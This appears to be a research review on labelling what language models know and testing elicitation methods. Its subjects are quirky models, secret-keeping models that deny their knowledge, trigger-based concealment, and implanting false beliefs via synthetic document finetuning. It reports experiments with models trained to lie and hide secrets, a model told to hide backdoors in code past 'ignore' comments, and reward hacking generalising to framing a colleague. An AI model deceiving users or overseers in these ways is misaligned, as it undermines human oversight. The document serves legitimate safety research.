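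Small changes to a prompt can affect whether a model answers correctly. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) shows Phi-3 Mini answering the same medical question correctly under three prompt styles and wrongly under two, one of which was role-play. The model would count as knowing the answer under a rule that accepts any correct response or under a majority rule, but not under a rule that requires consistency.

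More direct evidence that the prompt caused such failures comes from Ruscio and Thompson, who found facts that a model got right with one prompt layout and wrong with another. They copied activations from the successful run into the failing one, which restored the first fragment of the right answer in 56–89% of cases, depending on the model. When the activations came from a different question, the figure was 0–12%. Evidently, the successful layout led the model to retrieve information about that particular fact, and the failing layout did not.

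Average scores can hide changes in individual answers, because some facts can switch from right to wrong while others switch the opposite way. Calderon and colleagues compared wordings close to the source text with natural rephrasings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference in overall performance. Reversing the question had a clearer effect. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the order of the source text, but 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. A label based only on reverse questions would therefore miss facts that the same model can recognise.

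Restrictions on the format or length of an answer can also hide what a model knows. In the test by Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored lower than the 4B version (84.8% against 93.2%) because 113 of its 1,200 free-form replies contained neither YES nor NO. In the medical study, a limit of ten tokens per answer cut off some replies before the model gave a usable choice.

### "Not shown" and "not known"

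The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes facts that a model gets right however the question is worded, facts it holds but gives only in response to some wordings, and facts missing from its weights. An experimenter who has seen only wrong answers can't tell whether the fact is missing or the model needs a different prompt, because nobody can try every wording. The accurate label for such a question is "not shown", unless other evidence supports "not known", such as good reason to think that the answer was absent from the training data.

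Treating "not shown" as "not known" can reverse the conclusion about an elicitation method. Suppose a model reliably answers 40 of 100 open-ended questions under neutral conditions, and a method then gets 60 right, the same 40 and 20 more. If the experimenter has labelled the 60 questions that the model did not reliably answer at first "not known", the method appears to have recovered everything the model knew and supplied 20 answers as well. If the model in fact knew all 100 answers, the method recovered only 60% of them and supplied none. With those 60 questions labelled "not shown", the experimenter can report that the method recovered between 50% and 100% of what the model knew, and that the 20 extra answers need a separate check. Recovery would be 50% if the model knew the 40 answers that the method missed but not the 20 that it added, because the method would then have recovered 40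 of 80 known answers.

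## How can training fix what a model knows in advance?

An experimenter who sees only a model's wrong answers can't tell whether the right ones are in the weights. Researchers can address this by trying to build the knowledge in through training. They either teach the model to answer correctly in one situation and wrongly in another, or give it a secret that it must use but not admit to. Cooney and colleagues call this instillation evidence, because the label rests on how the model was trained, and they don't consider it sufficient by itself. A model can learn something other than what the researchers tried to teach it.

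### Quirky models

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues made "quirky" models that answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. They taught each model both behaviors in a single round of fine-tuning. There is one model for each pairing of eight base models and 12 datasets, 96 in total. Every question has two possible answers, such as whether a product review is positive or negative.

Bob's mistakes follow systematic rules. He takes the largest city in a region to be its capital, and he accepts any author with the right first name. The model can therefore apply the rules to new questions, and the experimenter can work out what Bob should answer.

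The model's answers for Alice supply the knowledge labels. If the model answers a new question correctly for Alice, its wrong reply to Bob probably doesn't come from ignorance. But when there are only two options, the model can also be right by guessing. If 90% of its answers for Alice are right and it guesses whenever it doesn't know, then it knows 80% of the answers, and about one in nine of its right answers is a lucky guess. A single round of answers for Alice is therefore better evidence of how much of a dataset the model knows than of whether it knows a particular answer.

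The labels also don't show that the model is lying to Bob. Four of the datasets ask about the character's opinion, as in "Does Bob think that this city is the capital?" If Bob assumes that each region's largest city is its capital, "yes" is a true answer about any of those cities. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises a similar doubt about any model trained to answer wrongly when it sees a trigger, since the training may lead it to believe that the trigger changes which answer is right.

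### The gap between floor and ceiling

Quirky models also let researchers score an elicitation method by what share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling it closes. Mallen and colleagues call this score performance gap recovered. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on Alice's prompts with correct labels, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels. Both probes read the model's final layer, and the researchers score both against the truth.

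The measure broke down on the capitals dataset because the floor, 0.89, was only 0.04 below the ceiling. Fine-tuning had largely failed to teach Bob's rule, and in many regions the largest city is the capital anyway. Dividing by a gap of 0.04 multiplies every difference by 25, so a probe with a respectable AUROC of 0.85 gets (0.85 − 0.89) / 0.04 = −1. If sampling error had put the floor at 0.90 and the ceiling at 0.92, the same probe would get −2.5. On the squaring dataset, with a floor of 0.26 and a ceiling of 0.82, errors of that size would move the score of a probe at 0.60 only from 0.607 to 0.611.

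When the gap is this narrow, the problem is in the testbed. Bob's prompts revealed almost as much about the truth as Alice's, so the model was withholding very little and a method had almost nothing to recover. Experimenters can detect this by measuring the floor and ceiling before they test any method.

A low ceiling points to a different problem, that the model has not learned the task. On the hardest quarter of the modular addition questions, the floor was 0.48 and the ceiling only 0.60, so the model's activations barely distinguished true sums from false ones even with Alice in the prompt. This happened even though all of Alice's training labels were correct, so correct labels alone don't show that a model knows the answers. It also has to do well on questions it wasn't trained on.

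### Tasks with computed answers

Modular addition is one of five arithmetic datasets in the quirky suite, along with ordinary addition, subtraction, multiplication and squaring. Mallen and colleagues drew the numbers at random and computed the results, so the answer key is right by construction, whereas the keys to human-written tests often contain errors. This method also lets them make as many new questions as they like.

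Each question shows a sum with a proposed result, and the model labels it true or false. Bob's "correct" result is the true one with its first digit raised by one, so he accepts 4,816 + 7,395 = 22,211 and rejects 12,211. The difficulty grade depends on the size of the smaller addend, so 7 + 1,204 is easy and 4,816 + 7,395 is hard. This grading is rough, since most of the difficulty measures in the suite predicted the models' performance only modestly. Mallen and colleagues also advise against treating the models' scores as a sign of what humans find hard.

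Computing the answer key makes the experimenter certain of the right answers, but the experimenter still has to show that the model can reach them. When the model gets a large sum right, it is more likely to be calculating than recalling, so the result is evidence of an ability rather than a stored fact.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a simpler synthetic task. The prompt gives the value of an "access flag", 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The experimenter can be sure the model received the value only because it is in the prompt, so the task can't establish what knowledge the model has stored. In a version where models had to infer the value, none deceived rivals reliably.

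### Secrets that a model uses and denies

Quirky models give evidence of their knowledge on one kind of prompt and wrong answers on another. Researchers train secret-keeping models to use a piece of knowledge whenever it is relevant but deny having it when asked, so these models give evidence of the knowledge in their ordinary state, without needing a special prompt to switch modes.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Each model had its own secret word, a common English noun. In the training conversations, the assistant gave hints about the word and the user never guessed it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

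The researchers measured separately whether the models denied knowing their words and whether they used that knowledge. None of the models named its word when asked directly in ten different wordings. A second language model that read the hints guessed the word for 19 of the 20 models within ten attempts.

The hints evidently fit the word, but that doesn't prove that the model has worked out the word. A model trained on hints for "gold" could keep mentioning wedding rings and Olympic medals because those phrases were in its training data. Cooney and colleagues consider this hard to rule out.

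*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two more kinds of secret. One model receives an instruction such as "reply in Polish" in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. It follows the instruction but won't reveal what it says. This secret, like the access flag, is in the prompt, and the original model could already partly decode Base64. The other model knows whether the user is a man or a woman. Its training data contained 500 questions whose answers depend on the user's sex. For example, the answer to a question about iron is that women need 18 mg a day in one version and that men need 8 mg in the other. Another 150 examples taught the model to refuse to state the user's gender.

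To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave each one a task that depends on its secret. They compared its score with a floor, set by the original model, and a ceiling, set by the original model with the secret written in its prompt. For gender, the task was 400 two-option questions with different right answers for men and women. The original model scored near chance, and the trained models came close to the ceiling.

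This is better evidence than a training log, but the tests closely resembled the training. One test question asks how much iron the user needs, and a published training example covers the same subject. The Taboo test asks the model for a hint, which is what it was trained to give. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns about the same weakness in facts implanted by synthetic document finetuning, since someone still has to check that the model believes them.

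Cooney and colleagues therefore retested the gender models on new kinds of task. In one, the model translates a sentence like "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The model trained to treat the user as female assumed a male user 23% of the time. LIARS' BENCH later trained a model to treat the user as male, and it assumed a male user 49% of the time. Translators often use masculine forms by default, so the 49% needs to be compared with the original model's rate.

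Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models of their own that reason before answering. In the French example, the model notes in its reasoning that the user is female and picks "allée", but when the user asks, it says it has no information about their gender. The researchers kept only training examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. Such reasoning alone would be weak evidence of the belief, since a model trained on it may just be imitating it, so they also tested the models on the new tasks. The newer gender models behaved as intended in 60% and 78% of cases, depending on the base model. The researchers didn't expect 100%, because a model can often give a good answer without using the hidden belief.

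### When training changes the knowledge

Training a model on correct answers may teach it things the experimenter only meant it to reveal. A small model that sees many correct sums for Alice may get better at arithmetic. The labels are still correct for the trained model, since it knows the answers wherever it learned them. But the added learning matters if the experimenter wants to know what the original model knew, or wants the withheld knowledge to resemble what a model learns in ordinary training. Mallen and colleagues say that their fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's natural circuitry, even though they changed the weights as little as they could.

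One check is to test the model before fine-tuning. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) labels a multiple-choice question as known only if the original model answers it correctly in every rotation of the options. With four options, a model that guesses afresh each time passes on average one question in 256, and a model that always picks the same letter never passes. Dingeto then trained a version of Gemma 2 9B to answer correctly when the prompt contains a trigger and wrongly when it doesn't. If the original model already answered a question reliably, this training can't have taught it the right answer.

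But training on wrong answers could have damaged the knowledge, and a test of the original model can't detect that. The experimenter also has to test the trained model in the situation where it is supposed to answer truthfully. The right label for the trained model depends on the results of both tests.

| Original model | Trained model, trusted context | Label for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
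| Right | Right | Known, and not newly taught |
| Wrong | Right | Known, but training may have taught it |
| Right | Wrong | Not shown; training may have damaged it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Not shown |

An experimenter who doesn't test whether missing answers can be recovered may count lost answers as hidden ones. Under Dingeto's basic rule, an answer is concealed if the original model knew it and the trained model gets it wrong. That rule would also cover answers lost through unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge. Dingeto therefore checks whether a prompt, password or trigger brings the answer back without any change to the weights. An answer that fails this check may still be in the model, since light fine-tuning can restore some unlearned knowledge.

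A model's internal states can help distinguish damaged knowledge from withheld knowledge. A readout of activations picked the right option with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on answers that Dingeto's trained model was withholding, and 0.30 on questions the model did not know. After unlearning, the readout's accuracy fell to about the level for unknown questions. In the quirky models, probes trained on the correct labels identified the truth almost as well on Bob's prompts as on Alice's (AUROC 0.862 and 0.867). Training on Bob's mistakes had evidently not erased the information, though such a probe needs its own controls to show that it isn't supplying the answers itself.

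The probe's training data can reverse this kind of result. In Jayabahu's game, the true value and the answer the model should give are the same for an ally and opposite for a rival. A probe trained only on ally prompts could be tracking either. If it tracks the answer the model should give, it will be wrong about the truth on rival prompts, where its AUROCs for the true value and for that answer add up to exactly 1.

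Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to rivals every time. Probes trained on ally prompts had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival prompts, but probes trained on both kinds of prompt had 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was still easy to read, so an experimenter would have been wrong to conclude from the first result that lying had erased it. The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from mixing the prompts.

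Fitting a new probe to each version of a model can also create differences that aren't in the model. Jayabahu tested one model with 14 variants of a system prompt, without changing its weights. On one variant, a newly fitted probe scored 0.080 on rival prompts, while a probe carried over from a reference prompt scored 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly on new ally prompts. To check for damage from training, an experimenter should use one fixed probe before and after, or fit the probes on both kinds of prompt.

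### Secrets that stay out of use

A secret-keeping model may use its secret on only some prompts. The second study by Cywiński and colleagues included ordinary user questions where gender rarely matters, such as how to sit at a desk. A smaller model that read the replies guessed the user's gender correctly 51.8% of the time, which is about chance. The 400 questions had shown that the secret was in the weights, but the replies gave almost no sign of it.

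A model can also refuse to state its secret word without activating its internal representation of the word. Cywiński and colleagues use this to explain why reading internal states worked less well on direct questions, especially for Taboo. A method that finds nothing in a refusal may therefore have failed because the secret wasn't active then. The experimenter needs separate labels for whether the model has the knowledge and whether it used that knowledge in a given response. Only prompts that can't be answered well without the secret give good evidence that the model used it.

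Experimenters need to check that a model denies its knowledge as carefully as they check that it uses that knowledge. Cooney and colleagues use 78 questions about the user's gender and 80 control questions about things the model never learned, such as the user's hair colour. The model should be lying when it answers "I don't know" about gender, but not when it gives that answer to a control question. If it claims to know the user's hair colour, its other answers about what it knows are suspect. The first version of the gender model often confused "my gender" with "your gender", so its creators added 75 training examples in which it says that, as an AI, it has no gender. Before that, some apparent denials could have been answers about the model's own gender.

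Two of Jayabahu's models each gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag's value, so their answers were false 46.5% and 53.5% of the time. These rates look like occasional lying, but splitting them by the flag's true value shows that each model's answer never changed.

Secret-keeping models also provide few independent labels. Cywiński and colleagues scored methods on 1,000 prompt-response pairs each for Taboo and gender, but these covered only three secret words and two genders. If one Taboo model never inferred its word, every pair from that model has the wrong label. A quirky model has a separate label for every question, so a few wrong labels do much less harm. The earlier Taboo study did better by using 20 words, and training more models with different secrets would be a better use of effort than writing more prompts for the same ones.

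## How are false or new facts implanted in a model?

Secret-keeping models give researchers only a few secrets to test, and a secret word is not much like the facts a model learns in ordinary training. To study something closer to those, researchers implant facts by editing a model or training it further until it holds a new claim about the world, usually a false one. If a model gives 350°F (about 175°C) as the baking temperature for cakes, it could have learned this from any of thousands of recipes. If it gives 450°F (about 230°C), the most likely source by far is the training that the experimenter controls. The experimenter also knows when the fact was implanted and can ask the original model the same questions.

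A model can still guess an implanted fact even if the fact is false. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) asked four-option questions about the facts they had implanted. Models that had never seen the facts scored above the 25% expected from chance, because the wording of some questions hinted at the answer. The original model's score is therefore a better baseline than chance.

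### Putting the claim in the prompt

The easiest way is to state the claim in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. *Believe It or Not* used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to write 20 system prompts, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. That prompt worked better than 20 sample exchanges, eight of which repeated the false claim, and better than a pasted description of the false facts. Wang and colleagues found that prompting matched or beat further training for plausible claims but did much worse for implausible ones.

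Like the access flag in Jayabahu's game, a prompted claim isn't stored knowledge, so a method that gets the model to state it may only have copied out the prompt. The model's replies often make this plain. When an ordinary Qwen3-8B goes along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always names the prompt as its source, according to Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*

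They tried to train this habit away by fine-tuning one model on documents about roughly 10,000 false facts, each document preceded by its own fact inside a tag. They then put new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of replies that acted on the new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 0.09 to 0.86. The advantage is that one training run works for any number of facts. But the training teaches the model to treat whatever is in the tag as true, and the new fact itself is still only in the prompt. The method is therefore better suited to placing a model in an invented situation than to testing what it has stored.

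### Editing the weights

Direct editing changes the weights that seem to hold a fact, without any further training. AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. The activation for the subject ("the optimal temperature for cake baking") is a key *k*, and the layer's weight matrix *W* turns it into a value *v* that leads to the answer, 350°F. AlphaEdit first searches for the layer that holds the existing fact. It then records the activations for the subject, the old answer and the new answer, and computes a small change Δ to the matrix so that, as nearly as possible,

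(*W* + Δ)*k* = *v*(450°F) and Δ*K*₀ = 0

where *K*₀ contains keys collected from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The second condition protects everything else the layer does. Suppose that keys had only two components, that the Wikipedia keys used only the first, as in (1, 0), and that the cake key was (1, 1). A change that acts only on the second component would alter the cake answer and leave the others alone.

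AlphaEdit suits simple swaps, such as moving the capital of France from Paris to Rome, much better than it suits a story with many parts. To use it, *Believe It or Not* split each false account into single-sentence claims and had Claude 4 Sonnet turn each claim into a replacement of one phrase by another.

One false fact used in experiments with AlphaEdit is that Kansas voters approved an abortion amendment in 2022 by 52% to 48%, when they actually rejected it. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is too vague for the model to connect with the other edits. A fuller sentence causes a different problem, because the activation at the end of the subject also carries information about all the words before it, and AlphaEdit attaches the new answer to that mixture. Writing more versions of each claim did not consistently help. The edited models often adopted one aspect of a fact without forming a coherent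 account of the rest.

### Synthetic document finetuning

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model on machine-written documents that all treat the claim as true, much as the model first learned facts from web pages. The pipeline starts with a universe context, a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. One about baking cakes describes professional bakers who preheat the oven to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, along with olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. The added detail makes the claim more believable and settles questions that a bare statement leaves open, such as whether a year would still last as long if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

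A language model then condenses the universe context into key facts, such as the oven temperature and the frozen butter. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles and oven manuals. It turns each type into more specific ideas, perhaps a news story about a bakery that buys hotter ovens, and writes one or more documents for each idea. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a pipeline with 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact, 40 ideas per type and between 1 and 10 documents per idea. That makes 33,000 ideas and, at an average of 5.5 documents each, about 180,000 documents.

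In the last writing step, the model criticises and rewrites each document to remove leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]" and any sentence that reveals the true fact. Wang and colleagues at first reported that revision made a drastic difference, but they corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. *Believe It or Not* also tested a second round of revision, which made no difference or did slight harm.

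To prepare the documents for training, the experimenter puts the same short tag at the start of each one and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages, which give the model practice at writing about other things. The standard recipe in *Believe It or Not* uses 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 pages from C4, a large collection of web text. The model then trains as it did originally, by predicting each next fragment of text, except that the experimenter masks the tag, so predicting it doesn't count. The model therefore learns to write about hot ovens after the tag without learning to produce the tag itself.

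Most experimenters train lightly, with a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, so that a weight matrix *W* becomes

*W* + *s*·*BA*

where *A* and *B* are long, thin matrices and *s* is a fixed scale. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. At rank 64, the usual choice, *A* has 64 rows and *B* has 64 columns, so together they hold about one million, or 1.6% as many. Even rank 1, with about 16,000 numbers, implanted facts reliably when training passed over the documents ten times instead of once. Wang and colleagues got better results still from training all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B.

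The documents in *Believe It or Not* average about 500 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads), so 40,000 of them come to about 20 million. Writing them cost about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reuses the cake fact with the same number and length of documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used about 56,000 longer documents, totaling some 200 million tokens, again with a masked tag, an equal share of web text and rank 64.

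### How plausible the fact is

Researchers sort implanted facts into four classes by how strongly they conflict with what the model has already learned. The first two classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data is supposed to end.

| Class | Example of an implanted claim | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None, since the data stops earlier |
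| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news reports but not general knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |

The cake fact counts as egregious. Facts generally get harder to implant from the top of the table to the bottom, but the classes are only a rough guide. The probability that the original model gives the false version when choosing between it and the true one is a better guide. Across the 24 facts in *Believe It or Not*, this probability predicted success with an *r*² near 0.6 on most tests, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well. An experimenter can therefore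 screen candidate facts before generating any documents.

Plausible facts complicate labelling because the original model may already favour them. The researchers built many of the after-cutoff claims by reversing surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false version is the expected outcome. Models that had not been trained on these claims often chose the false version anyway. The same answer from a trained model is therefore weak evidence that training implanted the claim, whereas an answer of 450°F for baking a cake is strong evidence.

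Researchers also need to check whether claims labeled false are actually false. One of the "false" after-cutoff facts in the list is that attacks on Minnesota lawmakers on 14 June 2025 killed or injured people including Melissa Hortman and John Hoffman. Those attacks happened, so the label can be right only because they came after the model's cutoff.

Replacing an association the model already has seems harder than adding a new one. Jose and Stastny wrote documents that presented reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a loophole, as acceptable and useful to developers. The model then spoke well of it, even when challenged. But when later training taught the model to reward hack, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, such as one where it could frame a colleague, and did so more than a model that had never seen the documents. Other documents linked reward hacking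 to particular ethical stances, a connection the model had no reason to make before, and these did steer the later training as intended.

### What makes the documents work

*Believe It or Not* tested which qualities of the documents matter by having Claude improve poor documents one feature at a time. The original documents contained contradictions, vague references to the claim and obvious placeholders. Making them consistent with the universe context and making them state the claim more directly both helped substantially. Making them more realistic helped much less.

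It also made no difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were real, invented or missing. Even a notice at the top of every document saying that it was false weakened belief only in the egregious facts. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents taught models about events after the cutoff roughly as well as real news articles of the same total length. Carefully imitating real web pages is therefore probably not worth the effort, at least for models like these.

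With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more distinct writing prompts hardly changed how the model answered direct questions, but it greatly improved how well the model applied the fact in related settings. An experimenter could therefore train on paraphrases of the universe context if the model only has to state the fact, but needs many kinds of document if the fact should behave like ordinary knowledge.

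Implanting usually starts to work between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. For the more plausible facts, repeating a small set of documents works about as well as writing new ones for the same amount of training. It works less well for egregious facts, such as the claim that code reviewers skip anything below an "ignore" comment. The share of open-ended answers that agreed with this claim was 80% when the researchers used 40,000 different documents and 50% when they repeated 2,000.

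### The saliency problem

SDF can make a fact too prominent. For example, a model trained only on synthetic documents that implant a fact about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, may mention the drug when a user asks for advice on a career in health policy. Models also often revealed their implanted fact when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, because the synthetic documents use words of surprise far more than ordinary web pages do. This would be a serious flaw in an elicitation experiment, since a method could score well by exploiting a quirk that ordinary knowledge doesn't have. The masked tag and the web pages reduce the problem, and models trained with both could hardly ever name the fact they had been trained on.

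A team that uses SDF models to test the behaviour of AI agents found that the models recalled an implanted fact well when asked but did not use it during tasks. For example, a model might learn that European regulators prefer defensive programming but not apply this when rewriting software.

The team dropped the tag, because a model trained with it learns to bring up the fact mainly when the tag is present. In some experiments it also left out the web pages, so that less of the training showed the model writing about other things. Both changes make the fact more likely to come up during a task, but it also turns up where it doesn't belong, and models can more easily tell which claim somebody inserted. They seem to pick out the implanted fact because it is prominent, not because they doubt it, since they named it about as often when researchers asked which *true* claim they had recently learned.

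Documents closer to the test task also helped, such as ones that discuss the regulators' preference in the context of rewriting that kind of software. Pasting the test prompts in front of the training documents worked best, but some models then wrote like web pages and became much worse assistants. Both fixes teach the fact in contexts that resemble the test. That may be fine for studying an agent's behaviour, but recovering the fact from the same prompts doesn't show that a method would find knowledge the model acquired elsewhere.

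### Damage to the model

Training on documents can also harm a model's general abilities. Wang and colleagues found little loss in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B on tests of reasoning and safety, but large drops in GPT-4o-mini. They attribute the drops to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains only on an assistant's replies, so they had to present each document as the assistant's reply to a user message containing only the tag. Sutradhar and Roger report subtler damage, in which models trained on a single false fact become worse at telling real things from invented ones.

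The team that tests agents also saw garbled endings, where a reply starts normally but the model fails to stop and goes on to produce random fragments or text that looks like a web page. This happened in 2–10% of replies from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and almost never in those from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. The likely cause is that the documents lack a chat format, so the model partly unlearns how to end a turn. Adding end markers to the documents did not fix the problem.

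If the judge model marks replies with garbled endings wrong, a model that knows the fact may fail a strict threshold and be labeled as not knowing it. Lost ability can also make an elicitation method look worse than it is, for example if the method relies on the model following complicated instructions. Comparing the trained model with the untouched original can't separate these effects from the effect of the fact. The experimenter instead needs a matched control model that is as similar as possible but was never given the fact, such as a copy of the original given the same amount of training on synthetic documents about something else.

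## Does a model believe an implanted fact or only play along?

Even comparison with a matched control model doesn't show whether the trained model believes the implanted fact. Suppose a researcher trains a model on documents claiming that cakes bake at 450°F, then applies an elicitation method meant to get honest answers, and the model says that cakes bake at 350°F. The method has made the model less honest if it had come to believe 450°F, but has worked if the model was only playing along with the documents. The researcher can't score the method without knowing which happened.

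### Four tests of belief

Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a fact if it behaves consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense. For each fact they prepared two universe contexts, one for the false claim and one for the truth it replaces, and generated four kinds of test from the pair. (MCQ stands for multiple-choice question.)

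| Test | Task | Does the model see the true version? | Can it reason first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCQ Knowledge | Answer a four-option question about the implanted fact | Not necessarily | No |
| MCQ Distinguish | Choose between the implanted version and the true one | Yes | No |
| Open-Ended Belief | Answer an open question on the topic, which a judge model grades | No | Yes |
| Generative Distinguish | Read full descriptions of both versions and reason about which is more likely to be true | Yes | Yes |

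A high score means agreement with the implanted claim. Fine-tuned models scored higher than models that were not fine-tuned, but Generative Distinguish was the hardest test to pass. Scores on that test were highest for events after the knowledge cutoff, lower for events before the cutoff, and lowest for egregiously false facts.

The open-ended scores exclude refusals. When Wang and colleagues asked about recent events, models without fine-tuning declined to answer about half the time, and fine-tuned models about a fifth of the time, because they treated the events as later than their training cutoff. A fine-tuned model with a reported score of 90% may therefore have given the implanted version on only 72% of all the questions.

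The four tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem. Under the implanted law, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force between them to an eighth, rather than the correct quarter. But when the model had to choose between descriptions of the two laws, it identified the cubic one as false.

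In another experiment, the researchers told a model to hide backdoors (deliberate security holes) in the code it wrote. They also implanted the claim that human reviewers skip any code below an "ignore" comment. The model scored near 0 on Generative Distinguish for this claim, but it sometimes put such comments above its backdoors. Stating the claim in the system prompt instead of implanting it had the same effect. A model can evidently act on a claim that it rejects on reflection.

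### Belief depth

*Believe It or Not* adds harder tests to these to measure belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. Belief depth has three parts: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks (generality), whether the fact survives scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether the model represents the fact internally the way it represents true statements, which researchers check with probes.

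The behavioural tests cover 24 facts, nine of them egregious and five in each of the other three plausibility classes. The researchers implanted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using a convincing system prompt, AlphaEdit or SDF, and compared the results with those from the unmodified model.

Three tests measure generality. In downstream tasks, the model does a piece of work in which the fact matters, such as writing code for a smart oven. In causal implication questions, it answers a question about a consequence of the fact that doesn't mention the fact itself, such as one about safety rules for a commercial bakery. In Fermi estimates, it makes a rough calculation, from a few assumptions, of a quantity that would differ if the fact were true. One example is what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens presumably wear out sooner.

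Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false or the true version of the fact, but its instructions differed between tests. For downstream tasks, it had to call a response ambiguous unless it showed specific knowledge, and ambiguous responses were left out of the score. For causal implications, a response that never mentioned the false fact usually counted as agreeing with the truth. Suppose that 30 of 100 responses clearly assume the false 450°F, 10 assume the true 350°F and 60 mention no temperature. The first rule gives an implanted-belief rate of 75% and the second gives 30%. Scores on the two tests therefore can't be compared directly, but methods can be compared fairly within one test.

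Prompting and SDF both passed the generality tests, except for the downstream tasks on egregious facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed them. One implanted fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices set by Fibonacci ratios, an effect supposedly discovered in 2018 by a fictional Dr Elena Marconi. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology and neuroscience, the prompted model and the SDF model both recommended it and cited Marconi. The edited model weighed both sides without mentioning her.

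The judge has to look at the reasoning behind a Fermi estimate, because the number alone can be misleading. When the researchers asked about tuition revenue from courses that combine psychology and finance, the SDF model cited the Fibonacci effect and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited the effect but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the edited model, which did not rely on the effect.

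The implanted facts also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the training documents were in English. Surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses didn't weaken them either, which suggests that SDF does more than train a fixed response to a familiar question. But prompted models did just as well in the other languages, so the language test doesn't distinguish a fact in the weights from an instruction in the prompt.

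### Challenging the model

The robustness tests distinguish a model that believes an implanted fact from one that only plays along. In one, a system prompt tells the model that it was just finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the researchers show the model a passage that agrees with the implanted fact and ask what is false in it. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argues against the fact over four turns of conversation.

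| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, implications and estimates | Mostly uses the fact | Rarely uses it | Mostly uses the fact |
| Warning that training taught a falsehood | Belief drops sharply | Fails | Belief drops slightly |
| Finding the error in a passage | Often rejects the fact | Fails | Usually misses it, except for the least plausible facts |
| Four-turn debate | Often gives way | Fails | Holds on, except for some egregious facts |

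In the transcripts about the Kansas abortion amendment, the SDF model still said after the warning that voters had passed the amendment by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and edited models correctly said that it was defeated. When the researchers asked what was wrong with a passage making the false claim, the prompted model identified the result as the error. The SDF model raised a confused point about the timing of a six-week ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

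Some of these challenges are milder than they sound. The warning gives the model little to reason with, because nobody can work out from first principles how Kansas voted, whereas the model could check a claim about gravity against the orbits of planets. In the published debate with the SDF model, the challenger mostly argues that a four-point margin is too small to bring in a ban immediately, which is a weak argument because a simple majority is enough to pass such an amendment.

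Models also found the false claim in a passage more often when told that another model had written the passage than when told that they had written it themselves. Asking for a critique substantially lowered belief in the egregious facts but had much less effect on belief in the others. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B used the inverse cube law of gravity in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

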